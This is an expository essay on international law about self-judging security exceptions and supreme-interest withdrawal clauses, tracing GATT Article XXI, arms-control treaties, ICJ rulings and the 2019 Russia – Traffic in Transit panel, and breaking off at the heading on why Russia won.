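# Self-judging security exceptions and supreme-interest withdrawal clauses in treaties

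## How treaties let a state suspend its duties or leave

Most treaties contain clauses that let a state suspend some of its duties or leave. A security exception lets a state depart from one of a treaty's rules for security reasons while remaining in the treaty. A withdrawal clause lets a state leave, usually after giving notice. Many arms-control treaties have a supreme-interest clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Lawyers call a clause self-judging when the state that invokes it decides, wholly or partly, whether its conditions are met.

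States have relied on such clauses to restrict trade and to leave arms treaties, and drafts of a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) now contain them. The clauses raise much the same difficulty in each area. Few governments will give up the power to protect themselves in an emergency, but a government that alone decides whether an emergency exists may be able to abandon its obligations whenever they become inconvenient.

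### Exception, suspension, withdrawal

When France banned asbestos in the 1990s, Canada, which exported it, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's judges let the ban stand because trade rules contain an exception for measures necessary to protect human health. Like other treaty exceptions, this one allowed the measure while leaving France a full member with all its other duties to Canada unchanged.

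A suspension pauses a duty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty at the core of WTO law, lets a government raise a tariff above its promised level when an unforeseen surge of imports seriously injures domestic producers. Once the emergency passes, the promise applies again. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer calls this temporary release "escape" and uses "exit" only for leaving a treaty altogether. The line between an exception and a suspension is not sharp, and writers on trade often call both escape clauses.

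Withdrawal ends a state's membership in a treaty, but the treaty can delay it. President Trump announced on June 1, 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the agreement barred any exit in its first three years and then required twelve months' notice. The withdrawal took effect only on November 4, 2020, a day after the next presidential election, and the United States rejoined 107 days later (Huikuri 2023). It left again in January 2026, this time needing only a year's notice because the three-year bar had expired.

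### The default rules

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the law of treaties. It came into force in 1980 and does not apply to earlier agreements, including the GATT and the main nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The United States has never ratified it. Kirgis (2001) notes in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* that most of the convention codifies customary international law, which binds states through settled practice, so its rules still matter for those earlier treaties and for the United States.

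Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Because this duty covers the whole treaty, a state must also use a self-judging exit clause in good faith, and the other parties can object that its stated reason is a pretext. Good-faith review is a limited check based on this duty. The reviewer asks whether the reason is honest and plausible, not whether the decision was right.

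Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A state may leave one of these only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, traces this wording to a disagreement among the drafters. In 1963 one of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed a list of treaties that should run indefinitely, including disarmament treaties. The others could not agree on the list and settled for the vaguer reference to a treaty's nature.

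The rule applied to North Korea in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave the treaty, and the UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant in 2000, apparently accepting that it was still bound. An arms treaty without an exit clause might well bind its members in the same way, which is one reason governments insist on including one.

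The Convention also gives states two grounds for release that do not depend on an exit clause. The first, in Article 60, is another party's material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party may then terminate or suspend it. If it has more than two, the others can expel the violator or end the treaty only if they all agree, but a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, since one state's violation can make it dangerous for the others to keep complying.

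Article 62 sets strict conditions for invoking a fundamental change of circumstances. Kirgis counts five: the change must concern circumstances that existed when the states made the treaty, it must be fundamental, the parties must not have foreseen it, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot invoke a change that its own breach caused.

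Under Article 65, a state that invokes one of these grounds must notify the other parties in writing and give its reasons. Except in urgent cases, it must then wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. A state that leaves under a treaty's own withdrawal clause normally follows the notice rule in that clause.

Article 70 releases a withdrawing state from future performance once the withdrawal takes effect, but preserves the rights and obligations that arose earlier. The state must therefore perform in full during the notice period, and it remains responsible for any breach it committed before that period ended. Helfer sees this as a deterrent to states that want to withdraw and break the rule immediately. How much it deters them depends on whether anyone can detect the earlier breach and hold the state responsible.

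### Who decides: the wording

A small difference in wording can shift the power to judge from an outside body to the state itself. The health exception in the asbestos case covers measures "necessary" to protect life or health, so a court or panel can rule that a state's measure was not necessary. The GATT's security exception, Article XXI, covers action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. That wording leaves the judgment of necessity to the state, but the rest of the sentence sets further conditions, and lawyers have disagreed for decades over who decides whether those are met.

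Supreme-interest clauses go further by letting a party withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. American plans to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prompted an exchange, published by the American Society of International Law in 2001, over whether anyone could review such a decision. Kirgis thought the language appeared to give each party unilateral authority, and pointed out that the treaty had no mechanism for evaluating the decision. David Sloss, who as an American official had worked on North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), agreed that the matter was political and not one for a court. André de Hoogh replied that the International Court of Justice, if it had jurisdiction, could decide whether events were extraordinary and related to the treaty,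 because that is an ordinary question of interpretation. Cédric van Assche argued that a court can determine objectively whether such events have occurred.

The wording supports Kirgis and Sloss, because everything after "decides that" is for the state to decide, including whether the events exist. De Hoogh's point still holds in a weaker form, since the state must act in good faith and would breach that duty by relying on a wholly invented event. But he conceded that it would be hard to find a court with jurisdiction.

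### The supreme-interest formula

The formula dates from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American negotiators wanted a way out in case a country outside the treaty, China above all, began testing. The Soviet side saw no need for a clause because it held that any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. The compromise gave each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" on three months' notice to the others, without giving reasons.

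Later treaties kept the core of the sentence almost word for word and added duties around it.

| Treaty | Notice period | Who receives notice | Statement of extraordinary events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | Other parties | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Other parties, UN Security Council | Yes |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
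| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Other parties, UN Security Council | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Other parties, the treaty's executive council, depositary, UN Security Council | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | 6 months | Other parties, the treaty's executive council, depositary, UN Security Council | Yes |

The additions leave the words "if it decides" unchanged. They give other governments an explanation and more time to react, and where the Security Council receives notice, they involve a body that can impose sanctions. Even these requirements are unusual. Helfer observes that most notices of withdrawal are formal letters of two or three paragraphs that give no reasons, and arms control is among the few fields where a state must explain itself. The duty to explain may not restrain anyone. Ahlström's *Withdrawal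 from arms control treaties* examined the American exit from the ABM Treaty and the North Korean exit from the NPT, and found that the duty had moderated neither.

### Why negotiators want an exit at all

Helfer explains why negotiators include exit clauses even in serious treaties. A government cannot know how burdensome a treaty will be in twenty years, and an exit clause insures it against a bad outcome. With that protection, more states join, and those that join accept deeper commitments. Once the treaty is in force, however, states can use the clause, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome, and those that would rather cooperate have less reason to invest in a treaty that their partners may abandon. Making exit very hard does not solve this, because some states will then refuse to join and others will cheat when the pressure rises.

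States occasionally withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral agreements that states registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. These withdrawals were concentrated in 191 treaties, about 3.5 percent of the agreements.

The best-known survey of how states write these clauses is by Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*. They drew a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found an exit clause in 60 percent. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sample was bilateral, so the figures may understate how common the clauses are in large multilateral treaties. The usual notice period was six or twelve months. (By that standard supreme-interest clauses are quick. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*,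 places even a four-month notice period only at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed.)

They mainly wanted to know why the periods differ, and they tested two explanations. An enforcement problem exists when each state gains by cheating while the others comply, as with pollution or arms. Treaties with this problem tended to have longer notice periods, which take away the advantage of a sudden defection. A commitment problem exists when a government fears that it or its successor will later be tempted to abandon a policy it now thinks right. Treaties with this problem tended to have longer waiting periods, the years after joining when a state may not give notice. These correlations come from a mixed sample and concern how states write clauses, so they do not show that a longer notice period has kept any state from leaving.

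There is some evidence that slower withdrawal need not deter states from signing a treaty. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental treaties and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because a long period also binds the other parties. But few treaties had such periods, and states also favored types of clauses they had signed before, regardless of their merits.

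### Why using the clause should cost something

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked what keeps governments from using an escape clause so often that the agreement no longer constrains them. In their model, two governments first bargain over a penalty for using the clause, then set their tariffs repeatedly over many periods. In any period, an unforeseen shock can lead domestic firms to press harder for protection. A government under heavy pressure may break the rule for that period, accept the penalty and return to cooperating in the next.

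A simple model shows why the size of the penalty matters. Let *V* be the value of future cooperation to a government, *b* the benefit of breaking the rule now, and *c* the penalty for using the clause. Complying yields *V*, using the clause yields *b* − *c* + *V*, and abandoning the agreement yields *b*. Suppose *V* is 10, and *b* is usually between 1 and 5 but reaches 12 in a crisis. With no penalty, the government uses the clause every time, so the agreement does not constrain it. With a penalty of 6, it complies in ordinary periods, uses the clause in the crisis, and then returns to compliance. With a penalty of 15, the clause is never worth using, so the government abandons the agreement in the crisis.

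The history of trade law fits this model only in part. The GATT's emergency tariff rule fit it at first, because a government that used the rule had to compensate its trading partners or face equivalent retaliation. Governments invoked the rule 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but Helfer cites work by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc showing that compensation and retaliation dwindled over those years until they hardly mattered. Instead, a government using the rule had to show that it met set conditions, and other states could challenge its claim before WTO judges. Judicial review, it seems, can provide some of the restraint that compensation and retaliation once did. A self-judging clause removes judicial review or most of its force, so it depends more on such consequences to restrain its use.

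The model also assumes that the state eventually returns to the agreement. That is reasonable for tariffs, but a state that leaves an arms treaty may build weapons that no later penalty will undo. In that case, the length of the notice period matters more to the other parties than any compensation.

Each of the following cases therefore raises three questions. Who judges the reason given: the state alone, a court, or other governments acting politically? What consequences does the state face for using the exit, whether compensation, sanctions, lost benefits or damage to its reputation? And what can the other parties do before the exception or withdrawal has changed the situation? Negotiators most need to avoid an unchecked exit, one that a state can use for any reason, at once and without consequences.

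## Security exceptions before 2019: trade diplomacy and the International Court of Justice

Governments wrote the GATT's security exception in 1947, but no panel interpreted it until 2019. Before then, its meaning depended on its short text and on what governments said when one of them invoked it.

### The text of Article XXI

Article XXI has three paragraphs (reproduced in full in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) lets it carry out its duties under the United Nations (UN) Charter to maintain peace, for example by applying sanctions ordered by the Security Council.

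Most of the difficulty comes from paragraph (b). Its chapeau, the opening words that govern the list, allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fit one of three circumstances. It may relate to fissionable materials, which states use to make nuclear fuel and bombs. It may relate to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. Or the state may take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", the vaguest of the three.

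The dispute is over whether "it considers" applies only to the word "necessary" or also to the list that follows. If it applies to the list, the state also decides whether an emergency exists; otherwise, an outsider can decide that. In *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2023), Kho, McNamara and colleagues defend the narrower reading, which the 2019 panel also adopted. They argue that the list is closed and would exclude nothing if each state could decide whether its own action was on it. A state could then ban imports of reinforced concrete and call the ban a measure relating to fissionable materials.

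This argument is good, though perhaps a little hasty. A list that each state applied for itself would still constrain the state somewhat, because the state would have to name a ground in public and hold to it in good faith. But that constraint is much weaker than one would expect from such careful drafting.

Article XX, which contains the health exception from the asbestos case, forbids a state to use its exceptions for arbitrary discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. Article XXI has no such rule, so a panel needs another basis for rejecting a commercial measure that a state presents as a security measure.

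### What the drafters wanted

The clause began as an American proposal for the charter of an International Trade Organization (ITO). The GATT was meant to apply the charter's tariff rules until the ITO opened, but the ITO never did. The WTO's panel report *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) traces the clause's wording through the drafts. The first American text, of September 1946, listed security measures with the other general exceptions, as did a draft from New York in February 1947. The New York draft did not use the word "considers", and its ban on disguised trade restrictions also applied to security measures. The early drafts also let members take certain legal questions about the security grounds to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

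In the summer of 1947, the American delegation in Geneva argued over how much freedom the charter's security exception should give each state. The War Department's representative wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself, with no recourse to the charter's dispute procedures. Others thought that some countries would abuse this power and ruin the charter. One of them said "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to give states such an easy escape. The law professor Kenneth Vandevelde later studied the delegation's internal minutes, and the panel drew on his work.

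The delegation chose between two versions. The first covered action that a member considered both necessary and related to the listed subjects, which would have left both judgments to the member. In the second, "consider" did not apply to "relating to", so the member would judge only necessity. The delegation voted for the second version and submitted it on July 4.

Three weeks later a Dutch delegate complained that the terms "essential security interests" and "emergency" were so unclear that they might open a very big loophole. The Netherlands, for instance, might protect its farmers by claiming that an emergency existed because some peace treaties remained unsigned. The American delegate replied that a general exception for security interests "would permit anything under the sun", and that the listed circumstances were there to prevent this. The Americans were thinking of emergencies like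 the years from 1939 to 1941, when they had controlled their trade tightly before entering the war. The delegate said that states needed some latitude, but not enough to pass off commercial measures as security ones.

An Australian delegate then asked whether the exception, which had moved to the end of the charter, still fell under the dispute procedures. The Americans answered that nobody could claim a member acting under the exception was violating the charter, but that another member hurt by the action could still seek redress. This satisfied Australia, which dropped the idea of a reservation. Later that month a sub-committee deleted the clause on referring security questions to the ICJ.

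The panel concluded from this history that states were to judge their own interests and the necessity of protecting them, while the list limited when they could do so. The delegation's vote is strong evidence of what the Americans intended, but weaker evidence of what the treaty means, since the other governments had not seen those minutes and could not have agreed to them. The public exchange in Geneva is better evidence of the treaty's meaning, though part of it is ambiguous. The first half of the reply to Australia can mean either that an action which truly fits the exception is no violation, or that invoking the exception is enough to settle the question. The second half indicates more clearly that a state could owe something to the states harmed by its security measure, even if the measure was lawful.

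### Four decades of practice

The GATT had no permanent court. Members could refer a complaint to a panel, but until April 1989 this required consensus, so the accused state could block the panel's creation, its mandate and the adoption of its report.

GATT members themselves heard the earliest complaint. From 1948 the United States restricted exports of scarce or militarily useful goods to Eastern Europe while licensing them to countries in the Marshall Plan, its aid program for Western Europe. It said it wanted to keep the Soviet bloc from building up its military potential. Czechoslovakia, a GATT member, objected that "military potential" could describe almost anything, whereas Article XXI referred to supplying a military establishment. The United States invoked paragraph (b) of the article to justify the restrictions and paragraph (a) to justify its refusal to name the most strategic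 goods.

The GATT's *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949) covers the session at Annecy on June 8, 1949, when the members took up the complaint. Britain said that every country must be "the judge in the last resort" of its own security, though it also urged caution. Only Czechoslovakia voted for its own complaint; seventeen members voted against it and three abstained. Although the members heard the complaint and voted on it, later writers often count the result as an early victory for self-judgment. Cuba judged the complaint on its merits, stating that it had no factual basis and that the United States had justified its case. In 1951 the United States asked the members to dissolve its GATT obligations toward Czechoslovakia, and they declared both countries free to suspend their obligations to each other.

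That same year the United States declined to use the exception to defend its limits on dairy imports. Congress had imposed them under a defense statute that borrowed the language of Article XXI, calling the limits necessary for "essential security interests" in an existing international emergency. Denmark and the Netherlands protested, and Canada remarked that national security seemed to have little to do with cheese. The administration agreed with the critics, and a senior agriculture official warned the Senate that other countries would copy the excuse to keep out American farm products. The administration admitted the breach but failed to get the law repealed. The other members then authorized the Netherlands to cap its imports of American wheat flour at 60,000 tons a year, and renewed the permission until 1959.

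Ghana relied on the exception in 1961 to defend a boycott of Portuguese goods while Portugal was negotiating to join the GATT. It argued that each state was the sole judge of its essential security interests, and that Portugal's war in Angola threatened the peace of Africa. No GATT body ruled on the boycott, and Portugal joined the following year. The WTO panel later left the episode out of its survey of practice because Ghana and Portugal had no GATT obligations to each other at the time.

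Critics like to cite Sweden's 1975 import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. Sweden explained that its shoe industry was shrinking and that it needed to be able to make its own footwear in a war. Other members, whose own workers were losing jobs, doubted this. Sweden said only that it was acting in "the spirit of Article XXI" and offered to consult anyone affected. When it dropped the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977, nobody had ruled on its reason.

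In 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims as the Malvinas. The European Communities (the forerunner of the European Union), Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. They said they were exercising "inherent rights" that Article XXI merely reflected, and the Communities added that such measures needed no notification, justification or approval. Argentina answered that only Britain was party to the conflict and that the Security Council had not authorized sanctions. Spain thought Britain could rely on the emergency ground but doubted that the others could.

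Argentina asked the members for a formal interpretation of Article XXI that would settle, among other things, whether a state outside a conflict could declare an emergency for itself. The members could not agree on an interpretation, and on November 30, 1982 they adopted a procedural decision to apply until they did. Under the decision, states using Article XXI should take account of third parties' interests, and members should be informed of such measures "to the fullest extent possible", subject to the right to withhold secrets under paragraph (a). Every affected state kept its full rights under the GATT.

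The decision set no deadline for the information and assigned nobody to assess it. But it weakened the Communities' claim that a state need not notify anyone, and its sentence about full rights is hard to reconcile with the idea that invoking the exception ends all discussion. The WTO's 1994 agreement on trade in services kept the notification duty and made it firmer. It repeats the exception almost word for word, then adds that states must report security measures, and their termination, to the council that oversees the agreement.

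The longest dispute was between the United States and Nicaragua. The United States was trying to weaken Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and in 1983 it cut the country's share of US sugar imports, saying it wanted to reduce the money available for a military build-up and for subversion in the region. It refused to invoke any exception or to defend the cut under GATT rules. A panel applied the ordinary rules and found a breach. The United States let the members adopt the report but kept the cut in place.

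In May 1985 the United States banned all trade with Nicaragua, this time invoking the emergency ground of GATT Article XXI. Nicaragua said it was absurd to claim that such a small country could threaten the United States. The United States replied that Article XXI left this judgment to each member. It agreed to a panel only on condition that the panel not review its use of the exception. The GATT panel's report (1986) sets out the mandate, under which the panel "cannot examine or judge the validity of or motivation for" the American invocation.

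The panel therefore could not find the United States either in breach or in compliance. It could still have ruled that the embargo, lawful or not, deprived Nicaragua of benefits it was entitled to expect, which was the route to redress that the American delegate had described in 1947. It declined because no ruling could have helped Nicaragua. The usual remedy was permission to withhold trade benefits in return, and the embargo had left no trade to restrict. Nicaragua blocked adoption of the report, and the United States faced only criticism within the GATT for invoking the exception. The United States lifted the embargo in March 1990, after the Sandinistas had lost an election.

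### Agreement or restraint?

Those who regard Article XXI as wholly self-judging point to this record. Britain took a similar position in 1949, as did Ghana in 1961 and the United States in 1985, and no panel rejected an invocation before 2019. The record also matters legally because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later practice if it establishes the parties' agreement on a treaty's meaning.

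The practice does not meet that test. The WTO panel surveyed it and found no common understanding, and the debates support that finding. In 1985 Czechoslovakia said the American interpretation would allow any state to justify any trade measure by declaring its security threatened. India wanted the invoking state to show a "genuine nexus" between its security interests and the measure. Sweden agreed that each country defined its own security interests, yet a year later it said future panels should be able to examine Article XXI. Even governments sympathetic to self-judgment tended to claim less than complete freedom. The European Communities, for example, said a state's discretion must not become arbitrary.

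The absence of adverse rulings also shows little, because the accused state could block them. The American condition in 1985 is consistent with either view of whether the text barred review. A government certain that it did would have had less need to write the bar into the panel's mandate, but might have done so anyway out of caution. The protection in this case came from the mandate, and the panel said expressly that it had not considered whether Article XXI itself barred review.

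States seem to have held back from using the exception. The panel noted that most uses of the emergency ground involved armed conflict or acute crisis, although it gave the pattern no legal weight. The dairy affair suggests that major exporters held back partly because they stood to lose if other countries copied their excuses. The Soviet Union and Communist China were also outside the GATT for most of the Cold War, so Western embargoes against them needed no exception.

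This restraint was also incomplete. Austria limited penicillin imports for decades, explaining that it needed a local supply in an emergency, and lifted the limits only in 1990. The United States defended its oil import quotas under Article XXI, while the Communities complained that the quotas served the American oil industry. The panel's survey also omitted measures that states had notified under the exception without provoking debate, so it may understate routine use. On balance, the record is better evidence of restraint than of agreement, but that restraint rested on reciprocity and habit and was not enforced by the text or by any judge.

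Under the rules of April 1989, the accused state could no longer block a panel. In 1991 the European Communities cited Article XXI when they withdrew trade preferences from Yugoslavia as it slid into war, and Yugoslavia asked for a panel. The Communities had said in 1982 that no justification was required, but they now accepted Yugoslavia's right to a panel and asked about delaying its work. Yugoslavia's collapse ended the case before any ruling. Proposals by Nicaragua and Argentina to revisit the exception had failed in the negotiations that created the WTO. The members kept the 1947 wording unchanged in the new organization and, as part of the same deal, gave every complainant a right to a panel.

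### Two judgments from The Hague

Nicaragua had meanwhile taken its broader complaint against the United States, including the embargo, to the ICJ. There it could rely on a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. That treaty also had a security exception, but it covered measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, without the words "it considers" that appear in Article XXI of the GATT. In its judgment of June 1986, the Court pointed to this difference and concluded that the United States could not decide alone what was necessary under the 1956 treaty. The Court did not find the embargo necessary, and it held by twelve votes to three that the embargo and American attacks on Nicaraguan territory had breached the treaty.

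The Court and a GATT panel considered the same embargo within a few months of each other. The Court found a breach, but the panel could not make a finding. The difference in outcome was not due only to wording, because the panel's mandate barred it from interpreting the GATT exception. The Court did not rule on what the GATT clause means and, as the 2019 panel pointed out, used it only for comparison. The comparison is still a fairly reliable guide for drafters. If they write "necessary" without "it considers", a court with jurisdiction will decide whether the measure was necessary. In 2003, in a dispute between Iran and the United States over attacks on oil platforms, the Court again reviewed necessity for itself under an exception that lacked the words "it considers".

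On the day it announced the embargo, the United States also gave notice that it would end the 1956 treaty. The treaty required a year's notice, so it still bound the United States when the embargo began. An immediate exit would have removed the basis for this part of Nicaragua's case. The United States, which had stopped taking part in the proceedings, ignored the judgment, and no trade was restored.

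The Court examined a self-judging clause in 2008. Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had been working in Djibouti, died there in 1995, and both countries investigated his death. In November 2004 Djibouti asked for the French case file under a 1986 convention on mutual assistance in criminal matters. Article 2(c) allowed a state to refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. France's ambassador then told Djibouti only that France was not in a position to comply.

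In the International Court of Justice's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), Djibouti accepted that France had wide discretion but argued that France had to use it reasonably and in good faith, and explain its decision. France argued that citing Article 2(c) was explanation enough. The Court agreed with France that the discretion was "very considerable", but held that France still had to exercise it in good faith. It then looked at the investigating judge's reasons, found that they fell within Article 2(c), and declined to order France to hand over the file.

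France nonetheless lost on a separate point. Article 17 of the convention required a state to give reasons for any refusal, and the Court held that merely naming the exception did not satisfy it. The Court said that "some brief further explanation was called for", partly because an explanation allows the refusing state to show its good faith (quoted in the International Law Observer). This finding was Djibouti's only remedy and a minor loss for France, but it shows that a court can enforce a duty to explain a decision even where it will hardly review the decision itself. This is probably the most useful part of the case for drafters, because a state that insists on judging its own security may still accept a separate duty to give reasons, and a reviewer can test those reasons.

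Keith (2008), in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, agreed with the outcome but objected that the Court had barely tested France's reasons for withholding the file and had done little more than quote a few sentences from the French judge. The sensitive material came to 25 documents, about 50 pages in all, in a file of 35 volumes. The French judge had not explained why France could not remove those pages and send the rest, although the defense minister had not objected to a partial handover. The judge had also mentioned matters that seemed unrelated to security, such as a Djiboutian official's failure to answer a summons.

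Keith proposed asking whether a state had used its treaty power for the intended purpose and without regard to irrelevant factors. He insisted that this would not mean second-guessing France's view of the danger. That distinction may be harder to maintain than he suggests, since asking why a state withheld 35 volumes to protect 50 pages comes close to asking whether it needed to. But a court that never asks such questions will detect misuse only when a state has put an improper reason in writing.

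Either form of review requires a court with jurisdiction over the case. The Court had jurisdiction over Djibouti's claims because France agreed to it after Djibouti had filed them. If France had declined, the Court could not have heard the case, and Djibouti would have had only the ambassador's letter.

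## Russia – Traffic in Transit: the 2019 ruling that set limits on self-judgment

Djibouti needed France's consent to bring its case, but a WTO complaint does not require the accused state's consent. Ukraine could therefore bring a complaint against Russia in September 2016 and obtain a ruling on the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT.

### The transit restrictions

Ukraine's government fell in February 2014 after months of protest. The country had taken part in early talks on the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union led by Russia, but the new government chose a political and trade agreement with the European Union instead. In March Russia annexed Crimea, and armed conflict followed in eastern Ukraine. The United States, the European Union and several other governments imposed sanctions on Russia, which responded in August by banning many of their food products.

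Ukraine challenged three sets of measures affecting goods that crossed Russia on their way to other countries, chiefly Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In November 2014 Russia stopped animal and plant products on its ban list from entering through Belarus and sent them to designated checkpoints on its own border. On January 1, 2016, the day the European Union and Ukraine began to apply their free trade agreement, Russia closed the direct route from Ukraine to Kazakhstan. Trucks and trains had to enter Russia from Belarus instead, with seals and registration cards that officials checked on entry and exit.

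On July 1, 2016, Russia extended this detour to cargo for Kyrgyzstan. It also banned the transit to either country of goods on the food ban list and goods on which the Eurasian Economic Union charged any import duty. The Kazakh or Kyrgyz government could ask for an exemption, but according to Ukraine, Russia had never granted one.

Article V of the GATT requires members to let goods in transit cross their territory by the most convenient routes, without discriminating by origin or destination. The WTO panel later concluded that if the measures had been taken in normal times, Ukraine would have made a sufficient initial case that all three sets broke this rule. Russia did not argue otherwise and based its defense almost entirely on Article XXI.

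### Russia's argument and the American one

Russia said that an emergency in international relations had arisen in 2014 and threatened its essential security interests. It claimed sole discretion to decide what those interests were and what protecting them required. It argued that a trade body was in no position to determine whether sovereign states were at war or in a state of emergency. Russia asked the panel to record that it had invoked the exception and to make no further findings.

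Ukraine replied that Article XXI was a defense like any other, so the state relying on it had to prove that it applied. If invoking the clause were enough, the accused state would decide the outcome of its own case.

The United States, which had claimed the same freedom against Nicaragua in 1985, took part as a third party, which allowed it to give its views in a dispute between other members. The Office of the United States Trade Representative, USTR (2017), wrote to the panel's chair that WTO dispute settlement could not resolve the matter. The United States at first said that the panel lacked authority to review Russia's claim. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, since WTO members had created it to hear this complaint. But it called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that no legal criteria existed for judging what a state considers its essential security interests.

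The panel's mandate required it to address the provisions the parties cited. But USTR's *U.S. Third Party Oral Statement* (2018) argued that a panel can address a provision without making findings under it, as panels do whenever they leave an unnecessary claim undecided. The American position was subtler than the Russian one, but it too would have left Ukraine without a ruling.

Most of the other governments that spoke thought the panel could review at least part of the claim. Singapore took a middle position and regarded the existence of an emergency as "inherently subjective", because a state's view of the dangers it faces depends on its circumstances. It wanted the panel to ask only whether Russia had acted capriciously.

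### Why the panel could review the claim

The WTO panel first considered whether it had jurisdiction. It noted that an international tribunal can decide that question for itself (paragraph 7.53) and that the WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for Article XXI (paragraphs 7.54 to 7.56). Russia's objection to jurisdiction could still succeed if Article XXI itself excluded the matter from the panel's review. That depended on how much of the article the words "which it considers" applied to.

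The panel saw three grammatically possible readings of "which it considers" (7.63). The phrase might let a state judge for itself only whether a measure is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or also whether one of the listed circumstances, such as war or emergency, exists. The panel tested the widest reading first and thought, as Kho and colleagues later did, that the list would limit very little under that reading (7.65).

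The panel then looked at the circumstances themselves. Whether a war exists and whether a state acted during it are matters of objective fact. The panel treated an emergency in international relations the same way, though it admitted that its boundaries were less clear (7.70 to 7.71). This is the weakest step in the argument. Singapore reasonably argued that two honest governments can disagree about whether tension amounts to an emergency, though they could hardly disagree about whether shells are falling. But courts often apply vague terms to facts, and vagueness alone does not show that one party should decide for itself whether a term applies.

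The treaty's purpose supported the same reading. WTO members exchange promises so that traders can rely on them, and Russia's interpretation would have made each promise depend on the "mere expression of the unilateral will" of the state that gave it (7.79). The panel then found that the 1947 drafting history confirmed its reading. USTR's *Responses of the United States of America to Questions From the Panel* (2018) had cited the same history as a reason to treat the clause as non-justiciable.

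In paragraphs 7.101 and 7.102 the panel concluded that "which it considers" does not extend to the listed circumstances, and that the clause is not "totally 'self-judging'". In paragraph 7.103 it rejected the American argument to the extent that the argument relied on the clause being totally self-judging. The panel added in a footnote that the International Court of Justice answers legal questions whatever their political background, so the dispute's political character was no reason to decline the case.

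### The test

Panels normally ask first whether a measure breaks a rule and only then whether an exception excuses it. This panel reversed the order. It held that an emergency changes the facts against which anyone must judge a measure, so that it did not first need to decide whether the measure would have been unlawful in normal times (7.108 to 7.109). Its reasoning on the emergency ground amounts to a sequence of five questions:

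1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? The panel decides this for itself. An emergency is a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state (7.111). Political or economic differences do not qualify unless they give rise to military interests or interests in law and public order (7.75).
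2. Did the state take the measure during the emergency? The panel decides this too, by comparing dates (7.70).
3. Which essential security interests did the emergency put at risk? The state names them, but it must do so in good faith and may not simply relabel its trade interests (7.131 to 7.133). It must also describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, or from a breakdown of public order, the more detail it must give (7.134 to 7.135).
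4. Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? The panel asks only whether the measure is "not implausible" as protection (7.138). A measure fails if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could reasonably believe the state adopted it for that purpose (7.139).
5. Was the measure necessary? The state decides this alone (7.146).

A state that fails any of the first four steps loses the exception, and the panel must then decide whether the measure breaks an ordinary trade rule. The third and fourth steps are a form of good-faith review, which the panel derived from the general law of treaties.

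### Why Russia won

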